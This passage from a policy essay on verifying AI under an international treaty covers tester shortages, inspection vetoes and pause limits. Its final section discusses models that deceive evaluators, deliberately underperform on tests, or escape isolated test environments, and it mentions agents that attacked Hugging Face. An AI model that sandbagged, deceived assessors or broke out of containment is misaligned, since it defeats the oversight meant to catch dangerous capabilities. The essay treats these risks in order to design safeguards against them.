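The shortage affects the rivals themselves. According to Delo, the main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has no central body for AI safety. Some of its government agencies lack technical skills, and many of its best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

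An international body could hire experienced testers from other countries' institutes, but most of the institutes on Belfield's list belong to American allies. A team of two Americans, two Chinese, one Briton and one Japanese might look balanced, but China would reasonably see it as four against two. The body would have to train people from countries such as Brazil and India before it needed their votes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Joint exercises on a harmless model would let Chinese testers take part without revealing secrets to anyone.

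The shortage is also a reason to keep the number of readers small. The biological case needs two or three expert readers, and the other assessors need only enough knowledge to question them. This makes the team somewhat less independent, because four of its six members vote on evidence they have not read.

#### Vetoes delay urgent findings

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately if inaction would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Executive Council's approval. The head could use this power to lower the training limit below the size of a worrying run, but that would also stop every other run of that size. The power would not help the head inspect a suspicious site.

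An agreement could let each rival's inspector pause a single run for 30 days, with no veto. A government might use that to harass a competitor, since 12 pauses in a row would stop a company for almost a year. A limit of two pauses a year for each company would cap the loss at 60 days. That would be expensive for an honest company, but much less harmful than letting the host government keep a dangerous run going.

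Slow procedures may also make force more likely. The draft allows governments to take "Protective Actions" against the development of superintelligence, including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. If China had good evidence about an American site and the United States vetoed an inspection, Chinese officials might conclude that they had no peaceful way to find out what was happening there.

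#### The model may act during the test

Locks, witnesses and sealed marks control people, but the model itself could also breach security, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Zhao's interview with The Indian Express, the dangers named in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance and not law, include models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments.

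Mixing nationalities does nothing to contain a model, so the team would still need a test machine with no outside connection. A model that deliberately gives poor answers may also fool the American and Chinese assessors equally, which is another common-cause failure. To check for this, the team could have the company retrain a copy to perform as well as it can, then compare its scores with the original's.

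Some tests are easier to isolate than others. A model can answer questions about biology without tools, so the machine running it needs no network connection. But a model has to run programs and attack a realistic target to show that it can break into a power grid's control system, and a mistake in the simulated network could let it escape isolation. An international body should therefore gain experience with biology questions before it tries hacking tests.

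In an emergency, either assessor should be able to cut the power alone, because a model could do a lot of damage while one assessor waited for the other to agree.
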